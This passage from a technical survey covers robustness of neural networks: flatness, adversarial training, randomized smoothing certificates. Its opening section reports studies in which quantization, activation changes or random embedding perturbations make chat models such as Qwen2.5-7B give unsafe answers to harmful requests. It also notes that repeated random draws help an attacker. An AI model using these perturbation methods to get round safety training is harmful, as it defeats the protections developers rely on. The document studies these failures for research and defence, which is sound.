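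A rate can stay nearly the same even when many individual answers change. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-7B complied with 13.3% of the requests it had previously refused, but its refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points because it also began refusing some requests it had answered. Even 8-bit rounding of the weights, which had no significant effect on the rates in Kaya's study, changed the judged label for 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts.

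Safety failed much more often when Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) changed activations directly. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, they compared random and gradient-based changes on 100 AdvBench requests. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B rarely complied before its activations were changed, but it gave unsafe answers to 89% of the requests with random changes and 100% with gradient-based ones.

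Those figures count a request as a failure if a change to any one of the model's 28 layers produced an unsafe answer. At the most vulnerable layer, the rates were 45% for random changes and 74% for gradient-based ones. Counting failures at any layer can give a much higher rate than counting them at one layer. If each layer had an independent 10% chance of failing, 95% of requests would fail at one or more of the 28. The random changes were also large, with the same spread as the activations. In one of the four models compared, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, random changes at the most vulnerable layer produced unsafe answers slightly more often than gradient-based ones (69% against 64%), so the gradient-based attack did not find the worst case.

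Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* that repeatedly sampling random perturbations of prompt embeddings produced unsafe answers.

### What could explain the contrast

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Chen and colleagues estimated the share of directions that are harmless, whereas Gu and colleagues' headline rate counts a success if any one of many attempts works. If 5% of random changes caused a harmful answer, more than 90% would be harmless, but 28 independent attempts would still have a 76% chance of at least one success. A single random draw is a poor model of an attacker, but random noise is more of a concern when the attacker can draw repeatedly and choose the result.

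The size and location of the change also matter. Gu and colleagues found a much higher failure rate than Chen and colleagues, and easier prompts can't explain the difference because both groups used the same benchmark, with models of the same name and size. Gu and colleagues changed activations instead of weights, and the changes were about as large as the activations. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the weight noise degraded ordinary language prediction, so it may have been outside the safety basin.

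The choice of prompts more plausibly explains Kaya's results. Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45% of the jailbreak prompts before any rounding, so many of its decisions were probably close enough for a small change to reverse them in either direction. A well-trained chat model refuses nearly all AdvBench requests, so its decisions on them can withstand more noise.

The effect of rounding also depends on the model. The same 4-bit rounding roughly doubled harmful answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no clear effect on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. A developer who releases a rounded model should therefore test that exact version against the original, on borderline requests as well as blatant ones. Kaya recommends adding an 8-bit version as a control, to show how many answers change when the overall rate of harmful answers does not.

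## Whether robust weights predict robustness to adversarial inputs

Networks multiply inputs by weights, so changing the weights can sometimes have the same effect as changing the input. But the two kinds of change are interchangeable only under conditions that real networks and attackers seldom meet, so a tester usually can't judge a network's robustness to adversarial inputs from a weight test alone. Among networks that have had adversarial training, weight test results do correlate with adversarial robustness, but a good result doesn't guarantee that a particular network is robust.

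### Rewriting an input change as a weight change

Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$. Changing the input by $\delta$ adds $W\delta$ to the layer's output, and changing the weights by $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W x$. If the two additions are equal, the later layers receive the same values either way. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this relation to explain why training against harmful weight changes might also protect against harmful inputs.

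Every input change to such a layer has a matching weight change. The smallest one is the closed form given earlier for a single layer, with $W\delta$ as the required shift in the layer's output:

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}, \qquad \lVert\Delta W\rVert_2 \le \lVert W\rVert_2\,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_2}.$$

An input change of 1% of the input's norm therefore has the same effect as some weight change of at most 1% of the weight norm. If no weight change within that limit would alter the prediction for $x$, no input change of up to 1% of the input's norm can alter it either.

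This guarantee holds, but weight tests rarely show that its premise is true. Random draws almost never come near the matching weight change. A worst-case search usually looks for one weight change that harms a whole batch, whereas an attacker can choose a different $\delta$ for each image.

The argument also fails for convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights at every position in the image. A typical first layer for CIFAR-10 has 64 filters that each cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 1,728 weights. An attacker can change an image's 3,072 colour values independently, and changes to the weights can't reproduce most of those changes.

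Conversely, a harmful weight change may have no matching input change, or only a very large one. Let $W$ be a 2 by 2 matrix with 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let $x = (1, 0)$. A weight change of norm 0.1 can add $(0, 0.1)$ to the output. To get the same output by changing the input, an attacker has to add 10 to the second entry of $x$, which is ten times the norm of $x$. If the 0.01 were zero, no input change could produce that output.

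### Embedding layers and text

Chen and colleagues apply this second direction of the argument to language models. The first layer of a language model is an embedding matrix $W$ with one column for each token in the vocabulary. A token enters as a vector with a 1 in its position and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying it by $W$ picks out the token's column. Chen and colleagues argue that any harmful change to $W$ has a matching change to the input $x$, and that fragile weights therefore explain jailbreaks as well as harmful fine-tuning.

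Every weight change has a matching input change only if $W$ has full row rank, meaning it can produce every possible output vector. The paper calls this condition "column full-rank", but a matrix with 3,500 rows and 150,000 columns can't have full column rank. Full row rank is plausible for such a wide matrix.

Rank doesn't limit the size of the matching change, as the 2 by 2 example shows. The matching change is also usually a blend of fractional and negative amounts of many tokens, which nobody can type because prompt writers can only swap, add or remove whole tokens.

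Some swaps do correspond exactly to weight changes. Replacing every copy of one token with another has the same effect as overwriting the first token's column of $W$ with the second token's column. The norm of that weight change is the distance between the two columns. Let $p$ be a model's average safety score under Gaussian weight noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $D$ be the square root of the summed squared distances for all the replaced tokens. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average score after the replacement is at least

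$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right).$$

In their example, $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.003$, so the bound stays above 0.5 only if $D$ is below about 0.0038. Two columns of 3,500 numbers that differ by just 0.01 in every entry are 0.59 apart, more than 150 times that limit.

The bound therefore covers only trivial edits. Chen and colleagues note that some pairs of tokens are close together, such as a word with and without a leading space, but only a small fraction of substitutions have a negligible effect. They call the analysis heuristic and say it doesn't extend to attacks that greatly change the number of tokens, so it doesn't cover a jailbreak that appends a long string of text. The embedding argument suggests why a model might be fragile to changes in both its weights and its inputs, but it doesn't show that a model with fragile weights has a short harmful prompt, or that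 one with robust weights has none.

### Flatness across adversarially trained networks

Flat weights could predict robustness in practice, even without a proof. Stutz and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained for 150 passes through the data on PGD examples with a budget of 8/255. They then trained many other versions, varying the loss, optimizer, activation function or training images.

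They estimated robust error with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. They measured flatness with the random and worst-case weight tests described earlier, using ten draws or restarts and relative budgets of 0.5 and 0.00075.

Robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness and 0.54 with worst-case flatness. Both measures are rises in loss, so lower values mean flatter networks. Average-case flatness accounts for about 72% of the variation in robust loss, and worst-case flatness for about 29% (the squares of the correlations). The table shows some of the individual results.

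| Training method | Robust error | Average-case rise in robust loss | Worst-case rise in robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment (altered copies of images) | 54.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AWP (harmful weight changes in training) | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Weight clipping (a cap on weight size) | 56.5% | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| Entropy-SGD (an optimizer that seeks flat regions) | 58.6% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
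| SiLU (a smooth alternative to ReLU) | 60.0% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Label smoothing (less certain target labels) | 61.2% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Baseline | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

AWP and AutoAugment had almost the same robust error, but AWP was flatter on average and AutoAugment was almost four times as flat in the worst direction. Entropy-SGD had the best average-case flatness but only middling robust error. SiLU was sharper on average than the baseline but slightly more robust. A single flatness score is therefore an unreliable way to choose the more robust of two of these networks.

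Stutz and colleagues explain the link through generalization. The best weights for the training images differ slightly from the best weights for the test images, but this does little harm if the loss is flat around the trained weights. In their baseline, both kinds of flatness decreased as robust overfitting set in. They attribute the weaker result for worst-case flatness to its sensitivity to the budget, which makes networks harder to compare. Variation between training runs of the same baseline probably weakens the correlation too.

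The average-case measure may have an advantage only when robustness is scored by loss. Across the 19 networks in the main results table, which are only a selection, the correlation with robust error is about 0.66 for average-case flatness and 0.69 for worst-case flatness. Confidence could plausibly explain why the results differ between loss and error. Larger output scores raise the loss on wrong answers and make the loss more sensitive to the weights, without changing any predicted label. Label smoothing, which discourages large scores, nearly halved the baseline's average-case rise in loss but lowered its robust error by only 1.6 percentage points.

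Flatness in this study also seems to reflect how far a network has overfitted. Stopping the baseline's training at its best point cut its robust error from 62.8% to 54.6%, close to the 53.6% for AWP when it was also stopped early. Stutz and colleagues sorted their fully trained networks into good, average and poor groups by robust error, and the better groups were flatter. With early stopping, however, the poor group had a lower robust error than the average group, 54.4% against 56.0%. Flatness is therefore probably less useful for judging which method is more robust if training is already stopped early.

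The average-case test also takes more computation than attacking the original network, because it needs a new input attack after every weight change. Attacking the original network measures robust loss directly. Flatness of the clean loss can be measured without an attack, but it was a much weaker predictor of robust loss. All the networks had some form of adversarial training, so the study doesn't establish whether the correlation holds for networks trained without it.

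### Whether random flatness is enough

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues added random noise to the weights during adversarial training and found that it flattened the loss only when its norm was at least 60% of the weight norm. At 100%, the network's loss looked about as flat along random directions as that of a network trained with adversarial weight perturbation at 0.5%. But the network trained with random noise was much less robust, because so much noise had kept it from learning to resist attacks even on its training images.

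This is good evidence that training against harmful weight changes works better than training against random ones. It doesn't settle which measure of flatness better predicts robustness, because Wu and colleagues judged flatness only from plots along random directions. AWP also greatly improved average-case flatness in Stutz and colleagues' tests, so a method that trains against the worst direction can do well on both measures.

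Wu and colleagues also found that flatter networks are not always more robust. Among five adversarially trained networks, the one stopped early was the flattest and had the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but it did not have the best test robustness. Its robust accuracy on training images was only about 60%, roughly 20 points below a network trained to the end. Raising the AWP budget to 2% gave the flattest loss of any setting they plotted but reduced robust accuracy on both training and test images.

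The two papers are compatible if flatness limits how much robustness a network loses between training and test images. Test robustness also depends on how much robustness the network had on the training images. For example, a network that gives every class a probability of 10% on every image may be very flat, but it can't tell the classes apart.

### A guarantee for one input

A correlation across networks can arise even if flatness protects none of them, for instance because overfitting makes networks both sharper and less robust. Walter and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICLR 2026, instead looked for a guarantee that applies to one network. They consider the last layer, which multiplies a vector of features $\phi(x)$ by weights $w$ and turns the resulting scores into probabilities $\hat y_j$. For cross-entropy loss on one input, its relative sharpness is

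$$\kappa = \lVert w\rVert_2^2\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2^2\,\sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j).$$

The first factor corrects for the scale of the weights, and the product of the other two is the trace of the Hessian. The last factor depends only on the network's confidence. It is about 0.020 when the top probability is 99%. When the top probability is 60%, it is 0.48 if one other class has the remaining 40%, and 0.62 if nine other classes share it equally. Other things being equal, the less confident prediction is therefore 24 to 31 times as sharp.

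Walter and colleagues then bound how much the loss can rise when the input moves by a distance of up to $\delta$:

$$\text{rise in loss} \;\le\; \frac{L^2\kappa}{2r^2}\,\delta^2 + \frac{k\,m\,L^6}{24\,r^3}\,\delta^3.$$

$L$ is an upper limit on how fast the features can change with the input, $r$ is a lower limit on the norm of the features, $k$ is the number of classes and $m$ is the number of features. The inputs have norm at most 1. The derivation rewrites the change in features as a change in the last layer's weights, then uses the flatness of that layer to limit the increase in loss.

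Flatness shrinks only the first term, so even a perfectly flat last layer guarantees robustness only over a limited distance. With $k = 10$, $m = 512$, $r = 1$ and $L = 10$, the second term alone reaches 0.69 at a distance of about 0.0015, a rise large enough to take a nearly certain prediction down to 50%. Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound to be tight in practice. It is mainly useful for showing which quantities matter, and $L$ matters a great deal even though it doesn't depend on the flatness of the last layer.

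The bound also assumes that the gradient of the loss is zero for the given input. The gradient of cross-entropy is never exactly zero, although it is close when the network is confident and correct. When the prediction is uncertain or wrong, the gradient term that the bound leaves out can be large.

### Confident mistakes are flat too

The formula for $\kappa$ doesn't include the true label, so a network that gives 99% probability to the wrong class has the same relative sharpness as one that gives 99% to the right class, if the weights and features have the same norms. Walter and colleagues saw this effect when they tracked sharpness during a ten-step PGD attack on a ResNet-18. Sharpness peaked near the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. They call the flat region on the misclassified side of the boundary the "Uncanny Valley".

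"Flat" here means low curvature, but a loss with low curvature can still be steep. With two classes, let $g$ be the true class's score minus the other's, so the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-g})$. The curvature with respect to $g$ is 0.0099 whether the network gives the true class 99% or 1%, but the slope has magnitude 0.01 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Reporting the gradient alongside the curvature would therefore distinguish the two cases, but only if the true label is known.

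Low sharpness can come from a change that has no effect on robustness. Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by a constant, which leaves every predicted label the same. Scaling up the weights this way flattens the loss only where the network is already fairly confident. In the two-class case, doubling the scores of a prediction with 99% confidence raises its confidence to 99.99%. The squared weight norm quadruples, but the confidence factor falls about 97-fold, so relative sharpness drops about 24-fold. For a prediction with 60% confidence, the same doubling makes relative sharpness about 3.6 times larger.

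They then attacked the scaled networks with PGD at the usual budget of 8/255. The original ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 0%. Multiplying the last layer by 100 raised robust accuracy to 93%, the same as accuracy on clean images. But the scaled networks still misclassified every adversarial example made on the original network, so the apparent gain was gradient masking. When an input attack fails on a very flat network, the result needs the checks described earlier before it can be trusted.

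Sharpness does help predict robustness to very small input changes. Walter and colleagues found that, for L2 changes of up to 0.025, inputs with lower sharpness tended to have a wider region in which the loss barely rose, though the relation was weaker on CIFAR-100. The usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is 20 times as large.

Sharpness might also help detect attacks, since standard PGD examples end up unusually flat. In a preliminary test on one network, a threshold on sharpness separated clean from adversarial images with about 92% accuracy. The test didn't include an attacker who knew about the threshold. Such an attacker could try to stop nearer the decision boundary, where the prediction is wrong but less confident.

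Chen and colleagues agree with Walter and colleagues that flatness protects only a local region, but they argue that this is enough for fine-tuning, which moves a large model's weights only a short way. Even if they are right, their argument doesn't extend to adversarial inputs, because an attacker can look for inputs outside the flat region.

### Sharpness-aware training without adversarial examples

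If flat weights cause input robustness, SAM should provide some robustness without using adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues found that it does, though far less than adversarial training. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with an L2 budget of 32/255 (about 0.125).

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (SGD) | 76.5% | 11.4% |
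| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.5$ | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when a developer can't accept any loss of clean accuracy or much extra computation. That seems fair, but the conditions are narrow. Mild adversarial training gave about twice the accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by only 2.2 points compared with standard training.

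The gain was also smaller for other architectures. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 43.6% for the ResNet-18 variant, but only from 39.6% to 42.0% for a wider network and from 21.3% to 24.2% for a vision transformer. When attackers replaced words in film reviews, SAM cut the success rate of one attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%.

All the norm-bounded attacks on image classifiers used small budgets, at most 32/255 for L2 and 1/255 for L-infinity. The usual budgets are four times as large for L2 and eight times as large for L-infinity. An improvement at a small budget shows that some decision boundaries moved away from the images, but they may not have moved far enough to improve robustness at the usual budget.

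A simple model helps explain why SAM's effect is weaker. Zhang and colleagues consider a linear classifier with one robust feature, which equals the true label ($+1$ or $-1$) most of the time, and many weak features, each Gaussian with a mean of only $\eta$ times the label. Small input changes can cancel the weak features but can't reverse the robust one, so robustness depends on the ratio of the robust feature's weight to the total weight of the weak ones. Compared with standard training, adversarial training with an L-infinity budget $\epsilon < \eta$ multiplies this ratio by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$. SAM with a small budget $\epsilon$ for weight perturbations multiplies it by about $1 + \tfrac23\epsilon^2$.

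With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, adversarial training doubles the ratio, while SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. Equal budgets for inputs and weights are not really comparable, and a deep network is not a linear classifier. But the linear model shows how SAM could make a network slightly more robust to adversarial inputs and still leave it easy to attack.

### Adversarial training can sharpen the weights

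Adversarial training makes the loss flatter with respect to the input, but it can make it sharper with respect to the weights. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, proved this for a linear classifier in a special case. The worst L2 change of size $\epsilon$ lowers the correct score by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$, so the loss under attack is

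$$\ln\!\big(1 + \exp(-y\,w\cdot x + \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2)\big), \qquad y = \pm1.$$

The term $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$ adds curvature of $q\,\epsilon/\lVert w\rVert_2$ to the loss in every direction perpendicular to $w$, where $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label under attack. A larger attack in training therefore tends to produce a sharper loss. Random input noise adds no such term because it doesn't depend on $w$. Yamada and colleagues show that with uniform random noise, the curvature goes to zero as the loss approaches its minimum.

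The proof by Yamada and colleagues assumes that each training example is at its own minimum loss. In this model, that means the attack exactly cancels each input and leaves the classifier at $q = 1/2$, no better than a coin toss. A classifier that still assigns 99% probability to the right answer under attack has $q = 0.01$, so the extra curvature is 50 times smaller at the same $\epsilon$ and weight norm. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for how large its effect is in a useful network. However, Yamada and colleagues saw the same trend in experiments with a ResNet-18, where stronger adversarial training gave a sharper loss and a larger generalization gap.

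This is compatible with the correlation that Stutz and colleagues found. They compared networks' robust loss at one input budget, and nearly all the networks had trained at that budget. In the proof by Yamada and colleagues, a larger $\epsilon$ changes both the classifier and the loss whose sharpness they measure. Flatter networks can be more robust than others with similar adversarial training, even if that training makes them all sharper than ordinary networks.

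Walter and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one, which was less confident. The trace of the last layer's Hessian was about 0.6 for the ordinary network and 1.0 for the adversarially trained one. Yet the region of nearly constant loss around each image was about 20 times as wide in the adversarially trained network. Ranking the two networks by lowest trace alone would therefore have put the less robust one first.

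## Certified radii for inputs and how to read them

Random noise rarely produces an adversarial example, but it can be used to prove that none exists within a certain distance of an input. The proof applies to a new classifier rather than the original network. This classifier runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label, a technique called randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the largest radius that Gaussian noise can guarantee.

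### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

Let $f$ be the original network, or base classifier. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ labels more than half of the noisy copies of $x$ "cat", and call this share $p_A$. If an attacker moves the input by $\delta$, the noisy copies move with it and the share of "cat" votes changes. The proof assumes nothing about $f$ except $p_A$, so it must hold even for the base classifier that would lose the most votes.

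A base classifier loses votes if its wrong labels lie where the shifted noise lands more often than the original noise did. At a point $z$, the ratio of the two densities is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. Wrong labels make up a fixed share $1-p_A$ of the original noise, so they do most harm where this ratio is highest. That region is everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test for telling two distributions apart.)

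The flat boundary lies at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. When the input moves towards it by $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, the share of "cat" votes falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Any other base classifier with the same $p_A$ keeps at least as many "cat" votes, so the guarantee holds for all of them.

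With more than two classes, the share $p_B$ of the runner-up can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$. "Cat" still wins if $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Most testers set $p_B = 1-p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This radius is never larger than the full formula's, and it certifies nothing when $p_A$ is below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can still certify such inputs. For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.45$ and $p_B = 0.20$, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18.

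For a linear classifier, the certified radius $R$ can equal the true distance to the boundary. If the input is at distance 2 from the boundary and $\sigma = 1$, noise crosses the boundary only when its component toward the boundary exceeds two standard deviations, so $p_A = \Phi(2) = 0.977$ and $R = 2$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A$ rises to $\Phi(4) = 0.99997$ and $R$ is again 2. For other networks, the smoothed classifier may be robust well beyond $R$, but no one can prove this from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone, because a base classifier with flat boundaries could have the same probabilities, and its smoothed version would fail for some perturbations just larger than $R$.

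The argument also extends to networks that output a number instead of a label. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) shows that if the output has variance at most $C$ under the noise, the average output changes by less than a tolerance $\tau$ when the input moves by less than $\sigma\sqrt{\ln(1+\tau^2/C)}$. For an estimated angle with a variance of 4 square degrees, a tolerance of 2 degrees and $\sigma = 0.5$, this radius is about 0.42. In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) add noise to the weights as well as the inputs.

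### The certification procedure

No one can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so a tester has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure.

1. Choose $\sigma$, and use the same value for every input. Train the base classifier on images with that much noise, because an ordinary network has never seen such images and may label them badly.

2. Pick the class. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label.

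3. Draw new noise, typically 100,000 copies, and count how many get that label. The first 100 draws can't be used again, because they decided which class to test and would tend to overstate its share.

4. Compute a lower bound on $p_A$ with the one-sided Clopper–Pearson method. The usual failure probability is $\alpha = 0.001$.

5. If the lower bound is above one half, put it into $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ and report the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

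If 90,000 of 100,000 copies get the label "cat", the lower bound is 0.897, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is 0.63. For each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius within which the smoothed prediction changes. On a test set of 10,000 images, this means up to ten false certificates on average.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet drops sharply when the base classifier has trained only on clean images, without added noise. The theorem still holds for such a classifier, but the radii are mostly too small to be useful.

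### How the number of draws limits the radius

Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, a finite sample can't show that $p_A$ is 1. After $n$ unanimous votes, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the largest reportable radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. The table gives this limit for $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$.

| Draws, all with the same label | Largest possible radius |
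|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

Taking ten times as many draws adds only about 0.3 to the radius at the bottom of the table. The linear classifier at distance 2 can't get a radius above 1.91 from 100,000 draws with $\sigma = 0.5$. With $\sigma = 1$ it would typically get about 1.97, because showing that a share is close to 0.977 is easier than showing that it is close to 0.99997.

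That many draws take a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on 2019 hardware. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total at over 1,500 GPU-hours for the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.

### The same formula as an estimate

Ford and colleagues estimated the distance to the nearest error as $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, which is the certified radius written in terms of the error rate $\mu = 1 - p_A$. They use the formula as an estimate for the original network, while Cohen and colleagues use it as a guarantee for the smoothed classifier.

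The estimate can't be a guarantee for the original network, because random noise may almost never land in a small region of wrong labels right next to the input. For the panda photograph described earlier, the estimate was far too long. It can also be too short. For one CIFAR-10 image, Ford and colleagues predicted a "frog" error at distance 0.081, but their attack found none closer than 0.159, though it may have missed one.

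A one-dimensional example from Cohen and colleagues shows how the two classifiers can differ. The base classifier predicts "dog" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "cat" everywhere else, and $\sigma = 1$. At $x = 0$ the base classifier predicts "dog", but it labels 54% of the noisy copies "cat", so the smoothed classifier predicts "cat" with a certified radius of 0.1. The radius therefore applies to a prediction that the base classifier doesn't make. It is also far too small, since the smoothed classifier predicts "cat" for every input.

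Error rates in noise are still useful for checking a claimed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences whose apparent robustness came from vanishing gradients, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that seems to resist attacks but does no better in noise is therefore suspect, though not necessarily faulty. An adversarially trained network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, became more robust to small changes without becoming more accurate in noise.

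### What the radius covers in use

To benefit from a certificate, a developer has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for every prediction. Predicting takes fewer draws than certifying. With 100 draws, each ImageNet prediction took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds. The classifier abstained when the vote was too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

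An attacker can exploit these abstentions without leaving the certified radius. Suppose the radius is 1 and $\sigma = 0.5$. If the attacker moves the input by 0.9, the share of votes for the right class can fall to $\Phi(0.2) = 0.58$. If only two classes receive votes, a classifier with 100 draws and $\alpha = 0.001$ needs at least 67 votes for one class to answer, so it would answer about 4% of the time. The certificate still holds because the right class has the most votes on average, but a system that must answer needs more draws or a certificate with a larger margin.

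The choice of $\sigma$ also affects the results. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) report certified accuracy for networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$.

| Noise, $\sigma$ | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.25$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.75$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.5$ | $r = 2$ |
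|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 32.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 34.0% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 51.5% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 29.4% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |

More noise makes large radii possible but destroys detail that the network needs, so accuracy at small radii falls. The zeros come from the sampling limit, which is about $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000 draws, so they don't show that the smoothed networks fail at those distances. Increasing $\sigma$ eventually shrinks the radii too. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that a class in a bounded or narrow region loses the vote everywhere once the noise is wide enough. In its experiments, the average radius stopped growing between $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$.

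The proof assumes the same noise level $\sigma$ at $x$ and at $x + \delta$. If a method instead chooses the best $\sigma$ for each input, an attacker who moves the input also changes the classifier. Sun and colleagues warn that early methods of this kind usually invalidated the guarantee, though later ones are sound.

### Converting between norms

Dividing an L2 radius by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, gives a certified L-infinity radius. The L2 ball has to contain the corners of the L-infinity box, which are $\sqrt{d}$ times as far from the center as its faces. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, therefore list the L-infinity radius for Gaussian noise as $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)/\sqrt{d}$.

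Converting an L2 radius to an L-infinity radius shrinks it severely. An L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 becomes an L-infinity radius of 2.3/255, and an L2 radius of 1 on ImageNet becomes 0.66/255, less than one colour step. Certifying the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 this way requires an L2 radius of about 1.74. At an L2 radius of 1.75, the highest certified accuracy in the main comparison by Sun and colleagues is 23.1%. Converting to the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, leaves the radius unchanged because a vector's L2 norm is never larger than its L1 norm.

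Hong and colleagues also use more noise on some pixels than on others. This stretches the certified region, and the size of the largest ball inside it depends on the pixel with the least noise. If one pixel has a tenth of the noise of the rest, the ball's radius is a tenth of the radius calculated from the noise on the others. Anyone comparing this method with ordinary smoothing therefore needs to state whether they are measuring that ball or the whole region.

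### Why an average radius misleads

Many papers summarize a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting wrong predictions as zero. Sun and colleagues show that this average can be badly misleading by comparing two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem. One always answers "cat", so it is right on half the inputs and on every noisy copy of them. The other correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every input. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, their average radii are as follows.

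| Draws per input | Always "cat" | Right in 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of draws grows, and the useless classifier always ranks higher beyond 200 draws. Its average would grow without limit as draws were added, while the other classifier's would approach 1.28.

This happens because $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ rises steeply as $p_A$ approaches 1. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much to the average radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Training methods can therefore improve the average by giving up on hard images. Sun and colleagues deliberately discarded hard images during training, gave easy ones more weight and searched for harmful noise. At $\sigma = 1$ on CIFAR-10, their network had an average radius of 0.844, compared with 0.534 for plain noise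 training and 0.815 for the best earlier method. But it labelled only 42.0% of images correctly at radius zero, compared with 51.5% for plain noise training.

Their network was still better at large radii, with 20.6% certified accuracy at radius 2 compared with 6.0%, so the gain is real. But the average doesn't show which inputs did worse. A face recognition system with a high average radius could consistently fail on some people's faces. Sun and colleagues examined ten papers that claimed a record with a customised model, and seven of the claims rested only on the average radius.

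### Certified accuracy and attack results

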